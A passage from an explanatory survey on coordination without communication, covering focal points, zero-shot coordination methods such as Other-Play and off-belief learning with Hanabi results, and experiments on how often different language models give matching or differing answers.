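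The ten cents can have a much larger effect through what the players expect of each other. Suppose level-1 players now expect the other to choose at random. Ann calls tails and Bob calls heads, because those choices pay them slightly more on average. At level 2, Ann calls heads because she expects Bob to, and Bob calls tails because he expects Ann to. They fail to match whether both are at level 1 or both are at level 2, even if the difference is only one cent. Players one level apart would match, but neither knows the other's level.

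Players would still coordinate on heads if level-1 players expected 60 per cent of people to call heads out of habit. Level-k theory can therefore explain the failures only if unequal payoffs distract people from the labels, or at least make them expect others to be distracted. Team reasoning explains the result less well. The pair earns 20.10 in total whichever side they agree on, and heads still stands out, so players who reason as a team should still call heads. Perhaps even a slight conflict of interest stops people from thinking as a team.

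### Giving the rules to artificial agents

Schelling salience depends on rules, which a programmer can write into a machine. Sarit Kraus, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Maier Fenster proposed doing this in 2000 for artificial agents that have to make the same choice without communicating. Aharon and colleagues, including Kraus, list the properties that the earlier work used to find focal points: uniqueness, uniqueness complement, centrality and extremeness.

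Imagine five boxes in a row, from which two agents must choose the same one. The first is the only box with a handle, so it has uniqueness. The second is the only box without a lid, which gives it the uniqueness complement, meaning that it alone lacks something the others have. The third is in the middle of the row and has centrality. The fourth is the largest and has extremeness. (Rotterdam, the only place on its list that isn't a tropical island, is another case of uniqueness complement.)

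Agents who know the same rules can still fail to match if they apply different ones. In this example, each of the four rules selects a different box, so two agents who each choose a rule at random match a quarter of the time, compared with a fifth if they choose a box at random. If both always try uniqueness first, they match every time. Extremeness also needs a further rule to break ties, since the smallest box is as extreme as the largest, and the boxes at the two ends of the row are equally extreme.

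Aharon and colleagues note that a unique focal point is guaranteed only under the strong assumptions that the agents score the options for salience and break ties in the same way. A single designer can arrange this by giving every agent the same program. Designers who work separately would have to agree on an order for the rules. This is another matching problem, but they would need to solve it only once rather than every time their agents met.

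The agents must also notice the same features. Geurts describes looking for a focal point as looking for the criterion that both players are most likely to know they have both noticed. Two people looking at the boxes can safely assume that both see the handle, but a robot with a camera cannot assume this if its partner's records contain only the boxes' positions and weights. For that pair, the middle box might be a better choice. Some later training methods avoid relying on labels, so that an agent's success does not depend on a naming habit its partner may lack.

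## How can learning agents be trained to work with unfamiliar partners?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring higher rewards. It ends up with a policy, a rule that gives its next action based on what it has seen and done so far. When a task needs two agents, the usual training method is self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself or with a partner that learns alongside it.

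Self-play suits two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess and Go, because all optimal policies in those games are interchangeable. In cooperative games, it matters a great deal which optimal policy the training finds. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Robots that train together settle on one side by chance and pass each other safely, but robots from separate training runs crash half the time.

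### Measuring the gap

Write J(a, b) for the average total reward when policy a plays the first role and policy b the second. Training run A produces a pair of policies, A₁ and A₂, and run B produces B₁ and B₂. The self-play score of run A is J(A₁, A₂). The cross-play score swaps partners between the runs:

XP(A, B) = ½[J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)].

Researchers usually train the agents several times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) and subtract the average cross-play score from the average self-play score. If the robots get 1 for passing safely and 0 for crashing, their self-play score is 1 and their cross-play score is 0.5, so the difference is 0.5.

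Private conventions are one cause of such a gap. Another is that agents in self-play practise only in the situations they and their partners produce, as *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out. A stranger may lead them into unfamiliar ones. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues found in *OvercookedV2* (2025) that this limited experience explained most of the failures in Overcooked, a cooking game that many researchers had used to test coordination. They built a new version in which the cooks have different information, and showed that coordinating well in it takes more than experience of every situation.

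*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) made this problem a research goal. Several developers each train an agent, and the agents then meet once, with no time to adapt. The developers may agree beforehand on a learning rule that isn't tailored to a particular game, but not on the policies it produces. In the original version, they also share no names for actions, so the agents can't use labels as focal points.

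### The lever game

Two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. If the reward is 1 for every lever, this is the pure matching problem from the first section, and players who choose at random earn 0.1 on average. Hu and colleagues lower the reward for one lever to 0.9. Players who choose at random among the other nine match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. If both pull the lever with the lower reward, they earn 0.9.

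Agents trained together through self-play never find this answer, because they can settle on a lever with a reward of 1. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, these agents got a reward of 1 with the partners they had trained with but failed to coordinate with agents from other training runs.

Other-Play changes what the training maximises. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two levers that pay 1 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the odd lever is not. Other-Play looks for the pair of policies π = (π₁, π₂) that maximises

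J_OP(π) = E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling.

Suppose a policy pulls the odd lever with probability q and otherwise always pulls lever 3. No symmetry moves the odd lever, but the relabelling spreads the partner's other pulls evenly over the nine levers that pay 1. The average reward is therefore

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9.

This is about 0.11 when q is 0, about 0.25 when q is 0.5, and 0.9 when q is 1. Other-Play chooses q = 1. The previous section's game with payoffs of 10, 10 and 9 has the same structure.

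Hu and colleagues also argue that no other learning rule would serve the developers better. Without labels, a rule that can produce "always pull lever 3" is just as likely to produce "always pull lever 7". A stranger's policy is thus a random relabelling of one's own, and J_OP is the average reward of playing with it. (The argument assumes that all the best policies are compatible with one another.)

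The programmer randomly relabels the game for each agent separately in every practice round. An agent cannot learn a convention of choosing "lever 3" if its partner's lever 3 is a different lever each time.

### Hanabi

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, became the standard test. Players see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint uses one of a limited supply of tokens and points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. The players try to build five piles, one per colour, each numbered from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Shuffling the names of the colours leaves the game unchanged, so Other-Play uses those shuffles as its symmetries.

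In the 2020 experiments, agents trained with a leading self-play method scored 23.97 with their own partners and 2.52 in cross-play with agents from other runs, which also used different neural network designs. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and another took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Adding Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Also training agents to predict which cards were playable raised the score to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

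Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two agents. The members averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so a high cross-play score among near-identical agents is weak evidence of how well an agent will play with people.

### Off-belief learning

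Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on symmetries. In Hanabi, two agents could still learn in training that a hint about any colour means "play your fifth card", because shuffling the colours doesn't change that convention.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, proposed a method that stops agents from reading such messages into a partner's moves. If a partner says that a card is green, the agent knows that the card is green. To conclude that it should play the card, it would need a convention. Off-belief learning trains a new policy, π₁, from a fixed starting policy, π₀, which usually acts at random. At each step, the agent works out what the state of the game is likely to be as if π₀ had made all the past moves, and then chooses its action on the assumption that everyone will follow π₁ from then on. If h is what the agent has observed and s is a possible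 state of the game, the value of its position is

V(h) = Σₛ Pr(s | h, π₀)·V^π₁(s).

A player who acts at random ignores the cards she sees, so her choice of move reveals nothing about them. The agent uses only facts the game itself discloses, but it can still give useful hints because it expects its partner to act sensibly on those facts.

The 2021 paper tests the method on the cat-and-dog game from the first section. Alice sees the animal. She can signal with a light at no penalty, give up 5 in reward to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal too, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can guess the animal, which earns the pair 10 if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or end the game for 0.5.

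- Under self-play, Alice and Bob invent a code for the light. With strangers they earn 10 about half the time and lose 10 otherwise.
- Under a cognitive hierarchy, which the previous section described, a level-1 Alice expects Bob to act at random even if he can see the animal. She ends the game and takes 1.
- Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as uninformative, so a guess is worth 0 on average and he would rather take 0.5. Alice expects him to guess correctly once he sees the animal, so she removes the barrier and they earn 10 − 5 = 5.

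For a given π₀ and a given amount of randomness in the agents' choices, Hu and colleagues prove that the method has exactly one solution. Developers who run it separately should therefore end up with the same policy, apart from training errors. They can also repeat the process, using the first policy (level 1) to train a second (level 2). A level-2 agent interprets its partner's moves as those of a sensible level-1 player, which restores some inference in a controlled way.

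The 2021 paper gives these average scores for two-player Hanabi. The last column pairs each agent with a program trained to imitate human players.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
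| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents came from the 2020 study and used different networks, so their row in the table is only roughly comparable. Agents that assumed no conventions scored nearly 21 points. With four levels of the method, agents scored almost as well with strangers as with their training partners.

The uniqueness result requires players to take turns. If both move at once in a one-round game, there are no past moves to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest putting the simultaneous moves in an artificial order and hiding the first from the second player. This works poorly in the lever game. The second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so a lever that pays 1 is worth 0.1 to her and the odd lever only 0.09. She picks one of the nine levers that pay 1, the first player expects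 this and does the same, and they again earn 0.11 on average.

### Practising with varied partners

An agent might also learn to handle strangers by practising with many different partners. How well this works depends on who the partners are. Treutlein and colleagues consider an agent that trains for the lever game with a population of self-play agents. Each partner always pulls one of the nine levers that pay 1 and never the odd one, so the agent's best response is to pull any of the nine, which earns 0.11 on average. Hu and colleagues tried training a population in Hanabi in 2020, and it also failed to produce high cross-play scores.

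Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, also think that a greater variety of partners often isn't enough. Their method creates virtual versions of a task in which some states are blocked, so the agent meets a wide range of partners who play imperfectly. They report better results with unfamiliar partners, including people. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) varies the tasks instead. Its agents train by ordinary self-play across many environments and learn to cooperate with new partners in environments they have never seen. This fits the finding that unfamiliar situations caused most of the failures in Overcooked.

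Developers can use records of human play to train agents whose future partners will be people. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that an agent trained on models of human decisions averaged 16.5 points in Hanabi with 21 people in a 2021 competition, 4 points more than the previous best agent. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents trained with human data did better with unfamiliar players than human experts did, though many experienced players mostly play with people they know.

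Human data can be scarce, and tests with people are slow. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, therefore released only 3,079 games for training, and they host programs that imitate people to serve as test partners. Scores also don't fully measure how good a partner an agent is. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that an agent's self-play and cross-play scores were weak to moderate predictors of whether people liked playing with it.

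### Adapting during play

The methods described so far fix a policy before the agents meet. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent instead learns about its teammates as it works with them. Stone and colleagues formally set out the challenge in 2010. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) describes the aim as an agent that can collaborate efficiently and robustly with teammates it has never met, on tasks to which all of them can contribute. Unlike zero-shot coordination, ad hoc teamwork does not assume that the teammates were also designed to work with strangers.

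*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) describes a common approach, which is to list the types of teammate an agent might meet and update their probabilities during play. Suppose a Hanabi partner is equally likely to be one of two types, the first giving 80 per cent of its hints by colour and the second 20 per cent. After one colour hint, the probability that the partner is the first type is 0.8. After two, it is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. The agent can then switch to the policy that works best with that type. If the partner is neither type, the agent may still become confident that it is one of them.

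*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed a test in which an agent first sees ten games that its future teammates played among themselves, then takes one player's place for a single game.

Adapting to a partner can earn more than making a safe choice if the game lasts long enough. Suppose the lever game lasts ten rounds and the partner always pulls the same one of the nine levers that pay 1. An agent that guesses in the first round and then copies its partner earns about 9.11 on average, slightly more than the 9 that two Other-Play agents earn. But if both players copy each other, they may swap levers every round and never match. Treutlein and colleagues cite an older solution by Boutilier, in which the players choose at random until they match and then repeat the choices that worked.

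### Methods in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary self-play works better than its early Hanabi scores suggested. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained agents using a standard self-play algorithm with a much larger bonus than usual for keeping their choices random. After training, the agents always took their most probable action. This method beat all the earlier specialised ones at Hanabi cross-play between agents trained with different random seeds.

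Their example is a small game in which two players each choose one of three actions. They get 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. Agents trained by self-play learn to match on the first or second action and get 2, but agents from separate runs average 0 when paired. A large bonus keeps the partner equally likely to choose the first or the second action. With such a partner, the possible gain and loss from choosing either of those actions cancel out, so the third action, which always earns 1, is best.

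Forkel and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, but that policy can be bad. It performed extremely poorly in Yokai, a newer test game. A large bonus would also fail in the lever game for the same reason off-belief learning does: a partner who pulls levers almost at random makes the odd lever look slightly worse than the rest.

Other-Play originally needed a list of the game's symmetries, which can be infeasible to find in a large game. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) learn approximate symmetries from trained policies instead. They count any relabelling that turns one optimal policy into another as a symmetry, even if it changes the game's details. They report that agents trained with these symmetries coordinate better with strangers than agents trained with the exact ones.

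Some games have no option that stands out as the odd lever does. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that must pick the same one of five cards. Other-Play stops them from always choosing green but gives them no other basis for choosing. The paper's method shows each agent a map of where its partner was looking one step earlier and trains it to look at the objects its partner will attend to next. The agents have seven steps to converge on a card before each makes a private choice. Of the methods compared, this one had the highest cross-play scores in this game and two harder ones. It works by adding a communication channel, which separate developers would have to agree to build into their agents.

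### What developers still have to share

Other-Play assumes that its best policies are compatible, but Treutlein and colleagues found games in which they are not. In their simplest example, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They get 1 for matching and −1 for differing, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. The levers have no labels, so the players can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch, and either plan guarantees a second match if both follow it. If they differ, they choose at random again.

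Both plans earn 0.5 on average, the most that Other-Play can achieve. But if one agent has learned to repeat and the other to switch, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the pair averages −0.5. If the two plans are equally common, strangers average 0. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that this kind of failure explains part of the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play scores when Hu and colleagues first added Other-Play in Hanabi.

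Developers who train agents separately can use a shared tie-breaking rule to choose among policies. Each developer trains up to 32 policies, scores them with the same function and keeps the highest-scoring one. The function is a neural network with random weights, which every developer generates from the same seed. Other-Play with such a rule is provably optimal for developers who share no labels, and in experiments it brought cross-play scores close to the best possible.

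They also argue that this defeats the purpose, because the shared seed is an arbitrary convention. A more natural rule, such as preferring the simpler plan, might favour repeating over switching. In another of their games, one player has an extra task in the last round. Other-Play can use that small difference to assign one player to change levers after a mismatch, but this is arbitrary, and it would be more sensible for both players to choose at random. No tie-breaking rule can select the random policy, because Other-Play never learns it.

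The developers therefore face coordination problems too, some much easier than others. Suppose each developer must choose between self-play and Other-Play for the lever game. The agents earn 0.9 if both developers choose Other-Play, 0.11 if both choose self-play, and nothing if they choose differently. This is like Hi-lo, and a developer does better with Other-Play if it is at least 11 per cent confident that the other will choose it. The tie-breaking rule also requires the developers to agree on a seed, which is a pure matching problem like choosing an order for the focal-point rules in the previous section.

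The developers must also train their agents for the same game. If one developer's simulator wrongly gave every lever a reward of 1, her agent would have no odd lever to find. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) studies this problem with a lever game in which each player sees a different noisy version of the rewards, much as in a global game.

Treutlein and colleagues propose that developers should be free to share general ideas about learning but not seeds, settings or code. They concede that the line between an idea and a detail is vague. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested how much the details matter by training Other-Play agents for Yokai with 22 versions of the code, which differed in, for example, network design and learning schedule. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played badly even with their own partners. In the remaining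 11, agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, and agents from the same version averaged 4.89. This is encouraging, but one team wrote all the versions, and they shared a base algorithm.

Changing the agents' rewards can have a much larger effect. Other-Play agents in Hanabi usually learn to signal which card to play by hinting its number. For the 2021 study, Hu and colleagues gave one agent a small extra reward for hinting colours early in its training, and it learned to signal by colour instead. Ordinary Other-Play agents averaged 21.77 points with one another and 4.05 with that agent.

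## Do separately developed language models give the same answer?

Other-Play and off-belief learning keep agents from relying on conventions that a stranger may not share. Large language models with overlapping training data, by contrast, may share many habits that nobody planned. Ballestero and colleagues cite several 2025 studies that suggest they do. Kim and others found that when models get a question wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer. Jiang and others, and Wenger and Kenett, found that models respond to open-ended requests in very similar ways, even when different developers built them.

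Ballestero and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether two models can match each other's answers on purpose, and whether they can avoid matching when a task requires it. Similar answers in ordinary use don't show either ability.

### Twelve open questions

In November 2025, they put 12 questions to 16 language models and to 301 people in the United States. Each question asked for one example of something, such as a city, a colour, a disease, a letter of the alphabet or a positive number. There were three conditions: free choice, a reward for giving the same answer as another language model, and a reward for giving a different one. (The reward was just a sentence in the instructions. People played with other people and could win an extra dollar.)

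Each model answered each question 50 times in each condition, with no memory of its earlier answers, which makes 28,800 answers in all. These are the average agreement rates:

| Who is paired | Free choice | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Two different models that try to match therefore succeed slightly more than half the time, much more often than people do. Some of the 120 possible pairs are not fully independent, because 13 share a developer and DeepSeek built three of its four models on Llama or Qwen models. But most pairs come from different developers, so shared origins alone can't explain the result.

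### How much of the agreement was already there

Ballestero and colleagues distinguish between primary monoculture, which is similarity without any incentive, and strategic monoculture, which is similarity that agents adjust in response to incentives. The incentive to match raised agreement by 17 percentage points among people, 16 among different models and 14 among copies of the same model. Different models agreed more than people did by 23 points in free choice and by 22 points when everyone was trying to match, so the incentive did not account for any of their lead.

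Percentage points may understate how strongly the models responded, because copies that already agree 58 per cent of the time have less room to improve. The incentive removed about a third of the disagreement among copies and a quarter among different models, compared with a fifth among people.

The averages also do not show which answers the models changed to. The models chose 1 only 5.8 per cent of the time when picking a number freely, but 78.8 per cent of the time when trying to match. The share of letter choices that were E, the most common letter in English, rose from 7.8 to 50.1 per cent. Both shifts look like Schelling salience.

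Trying to match sometimes made the models agree less often. When asked to name any professional athlete, they named LeBron James 68 per cent of the time. When they were trying to match, they named James 37 per cent of the time and Lionel Messi 34 per cent, with most of the remaining answers going to Cristiano Ronaldo and Michael Jordan. I estimate from the most common answers that agreement fell from about 48 to 29 per cent.

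The comparison with free choice is flawed because the instructions for matching and differing told the models to think thoroughly before answering, and the instructions for free choice did not. Several models wrote no reasoning in free choice and several sentences per answer in the other conditions, so some of the change may come from the extra thinking. GPT-4o is a useful check because it wrote almost no reasoning in any condition. Its copies' rate of agreement still changed, from 54 per cent in free choice to 74 per cent when trying to match and 39 per cent when trying to differ.

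The matching and differing conditions are safer to compare because their instructions were identical except for the reward rule. Agreement was higher in the matching condition by 45 points for copies of the same model, 44 points for different models, and 27 points for people. The models' answers clearly depended on what the task rewarded.

Whether models are *too* similar is a separate question that depends on what they are compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear when an analyst changes the definition of independence or the set of models and questions. Suppose two models each get 20 per cent of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4 per cent of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that neither model misses any, each must get 40 per cent of the harder half wrong. Even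 if their errors on the harder half are independent, both will be wrong on 16 per cent of it, which is 8 per cent of all questions. An analyst who ignored difficulty would see twice as many shared errors as expected.

The reason two models agree matters less for coordination. An agent in a matching game earns the reward exactly when it agrees with its partner, so the agreement rate measures its success.

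### Exceptions, temperature and partners

The 16 models varied widely. This table gives the agreement rates between copies for five of them:

| Model | Free choice | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | 37% | 74% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 74% | 39% |

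Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 each matched itself less often when trying to than when choosing freely. Agreement fell from 71 to 66 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 69 to 65 for Phi-4. All three models wrote almost no reasoning when choosing freely and a few sentences per answer when trying to match. The reasoning may have lowered agreement by bringing up alternatives to a strong first response, although Llama 3.3 also began to write out its reasoning and its agreement rose from 68 to 81 per cent.

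Gemma 3 had the highest matching score, but its matching score was just as high when the task was to give different answers. Its copies may have changed their answers to suit the task, but if so, they changed them in the same way. A test that rewarded only matching would have ranked Gemma 3 as the best coordinator.

Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters into a model's choice of words, also affects agreement. At the lowest temperature, a model nearly always picks the most probable word. Ballestero and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten of the models at their lowest and highest temperatures. The lowest temperature raised agreement in all three conditions, which improves matching but makes differing harder. The highest temperature reduced agreement, but not by enough to rule out chance. At both temperatures, the models were still better than people at matching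 and worse at differing.

Changing the description of the partner made little difference overall. The original instructions described the partner as another language model, while further runs described it as an identical copy of the model or as a person. Describing it as a copy raised agreement by 1.7 points in the matching task and lowered it by 2.0 points in the differing task, but neither change was statistically significant. Describing it as a person changed agreement by about a point. However, models not built for step-by-step reasoning became substantially better at differing when told they were playing with a copy.

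The models did register this information. A second model classified their written reasoning and found that they usually described the partner correctly if they mentioned it at all. The share of reasoning it classified as referring to a strategy rose by 68 points between free choice and matching, while agreement between copies rose by only 14, so a model can describe a sensible way to coordinate without becoming much better at it.

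### Agreement with people

Models that match one another well may still match people poorly. The table below gives estimates of how often various pairs would agree if both were trying to match, based on the most common answers that Ballestero and colleagues list for each question. The experiment did not pair people with models.

| Question | People's top answer | Models' top answer | Two people | Two models | A person and a model |
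|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Rose, 84% | Rose, 94% | 71% | 88% | 79% |
| Letter | A, 73% | E, 50% | 54% | 47% | 37% |
| City | New York, 50% | Paris, 53% | 31% | 37% | 26% |
| Car maker | Ford, 47% | Toyota, 98% | 30% | 96% | 23% |
| Month | November, 36% | January, 51% | 22% | 30% | 16% |

On four of these five questions, a person would coordinate better with another person than with a model. The participants all lived in the United States, which may explain the answers "Ford" and "New York". They also answered in November, so they all had the current month as a cue, whereas the models' instructions did not mention the date.

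These estimates use answers the models gave when they expected to play with another model. Telling a model that its partner is a person barely changed how often its copies agreed, but it could have changed which answer they agreed on.

### Questions with a list of options

Aharon and colleagues compared models with people more directly by giving more than 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the 28 questions that Bardsley and colleagues had used in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question came with a list of options, unlike the open questions above. The researchers put each list in three random orders, and each model answered 30 times per order.

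The main analysis covers seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, whose full written reasoning is available. When Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers from all seven, the models did about as well as people at matching in Amsterdam and clearly worse in Nottingham. The models did better within a single family. The scores below are agreement rates multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1.

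| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, free choice | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, trying to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, free choice | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, trying to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

As in the other experiment, the models began far ahead. But here people gained 0.73 and 0.98 from trying to match, while neither family of models gained more than 0.29. People's free choices were close to random, but they nearly caught up with the models or overtook them by thinking about what a partner would choose.

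Three of the Nottingham questions produced the largest gaps:

- The options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy. People trying to match chose money and agreed 87 per cent of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and agreed 54 per cent of the time, slightly less than when they chose freely.
- Given five times of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two options.
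- Given Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida. The models tended to take whichever option came first in the list.

Choosing the first option works only if both agents see the list in the same order. If each sees five options in an independently random order, they will choose the same one a fifth of the time, just as they would by picking at random.

Aharon and colleagues ran the two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning levels and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve results and sometimes made them worse. The larger model often wrote a long analysis and then picked the first option anyway. Models can also find a rule that few people would think of. When asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime, while people mostly preferred 2000.

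### Telling models what to look for

Aharon and colleagues then changed the instructions. In one version they recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, and in another they explained the four focal-point rules from the section on focal points. Neither had much effect overall. In a third, they told the model that it was from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), that its partner was a person from the same place, and that it should choose what the two of them would like. With these instructions, the pooled models did at least as well as people in both cities. On the question about times of the week, agreement rose to 95 per cent, nearly all of it on Saturday night.

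The paper calls this a "culture" prompt, but it changes the partner and the basis for choosing as well as the place, so it is hard to tell which change made the difference. It is also a shared instruction, so two developers whose agents need to match would both have to think of adding it.

A higher score does not guarantee better coordination with people, either. When the instructions recommended picking the odd one out, the models switched from choosing the first state in the list to choosing Ontario, the only Canadian option. They then agreed with one another 57 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as people did. But people had agreed on Florida, so a person and a model would usually have failed to match.

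Aharon and colleagues compared a sample of human answers with a mixed sample of answers from people and GPT-oss-120B. Adding the model lowered the score for matching by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. With the culture prompt, the score fell by 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham.

Models did better with people in the Bargaining Table game, where the layout suggests an obvious rule. Two players each have a square on a nine-by-nine board, and several discs of different values lie between them. Each player privately assigns every disc to one of the two. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Each player therefore wants more discs, but both lose if they claim the same one.

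Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss-120B with recorded choices from a group of students. Over all the games, the model and its human partner together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two people. The model behaved much like a simple program that gives each disc to the nearest player. That program earned 66 or 76 points with a human partner, depending on which side it played.

### When similarity becomes a cost

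In coordinated divergence, the chance of success is one minus the agreement rate, so two copies of a model that always gives its most probable answer will fail every time.

The models in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment usually understood that they should avoid obvious answers, and their written reasoning in the differing condition was mostly about choosing something obscure. But they tended to choose the same obscure answers. Across all 16 models, 33 per cent of the letters they chose were Q, 30 per cent of the months were September, and 27 per cent of the colours were teal. Avoiding the obvious answer is one step of level-k reasoning, which works with a partner who gives the obvious answer but fails with one who has taken the same step.

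Using different models cuts agreement from 27 to 9 per cent, which removes much of the problem. Giving the models personas was less useful. Ballestero and colleagues assigned them the age, occupation and other traits of people in the human sample, which made them behave more like people. But the personas made it harder for different models to match and no easier for them to differ.

When asked to list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies of a model agreed 12 per cent of the time, less than half as often as when they were trying to differ. Truly random picks from identical lists would have agreed about 2 per cent of the time, so the models did not randomise very well, but they did it well enough to reduce agreement.

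Shared answers can also be harmful outside games. If several employers use similar models to screen applicants, a person whom one model wrongly rejects may be rejected by the others. Ballestero and colleagues point out that employers may have reasons to make their choices more or less alike, so similarity in an ordinary test only partly predicts what happens in a market.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied a version of this problem in which agents compete for a limited resource. In each round, N agents decide at the same time whether to request one unit, such as a share of electricity or computing power. If more than C of them do, the system is overloaded. An agent wins a point if it requests a unit and there is no overload, or if it makes no request and there is an overload. Otherwise it loses a point. The agents could not communicate, but they saw how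 many had made requests in recent rounds.

For comparison, Mori and Johnson use agents that each request a unit at random with probability C/N, so that average demand equals capacity. With four agents and a capacity of two, each requests half the time, and overload occurs when three or four do so:

4 × (1/2)⁴ + (1/2)⁴ = 5/16, or about 31 per cent.

Groups of smaller language models overloaded the system in 54 per cent of rounds, while groups of larger ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5 per cent.

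Mori and Johnson suggest that agents with similar reasoning move together. If p is the probability that an agent requests a unit and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of total demand is

N·p(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With four agents and p = 1/2, the variance in the number of requests is 1 if they choose independently and 4 if they always make the same choice. In the second case, all four request a unit in half of the rounds, so the system is overloaded 50 per cent of the time instead of 31 per cent.

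Correlation cannot be the whole explanation, though. At that rate of requests, perfectly synchronised agents would overload the system in only 50 per cent of rounds. No pattern of choices with an average demand of two can overload it in more than two thirds of rounds, and reaching that limit would take exactly three requests in each overloaded round and none in the rest. The larger models overloaded it in 72.5 per cent of rounds, so they must have requested too often. Four independent agents that each made a request 74 per cent of the time would produce the same overload rate.

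Other runs support this reading. Mori and Johnson gave all three agents in a group the same temperament and set the capacity to one. Overload ranged from 25 per cent for cautious agents to 89 per cent for optimistic ones, but the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. They were alike mainly in how often they made requests. The comparison between larger and smaller models is also uncertain. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the two sets of runs may have differed in temperament and in the amount of added randomness.

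The proposed remedy works whichever explanation is right. A language model would set the probability that its agent makes a request. Each time, a random draw would then determine whether the agent makes one.

### Newer models

Most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear how well the agreement rates between different developers' models describe current systems. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests some newer models, including Gemma 4 e4B, but pairs each only with copies of itself and tells it that it is playing a copy. In most two-player games, the copies scored above a benchmark based on Nash equilibrium, and larger models were not reliably better. Open-weight models (those anyone can download) scored below the benchmark when the two players had to choose different options, or when each player would score more by matching on a different option.

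Groups were much less successful than pairs. With three actions to choose from, most models scored below the benchmark in team games. Gemma 4 e4B and DeepSeek-R1 14B did best with two actions, but with more than two they kept their advantage in only one type of team game.

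## What do language models do when no convention is shared?

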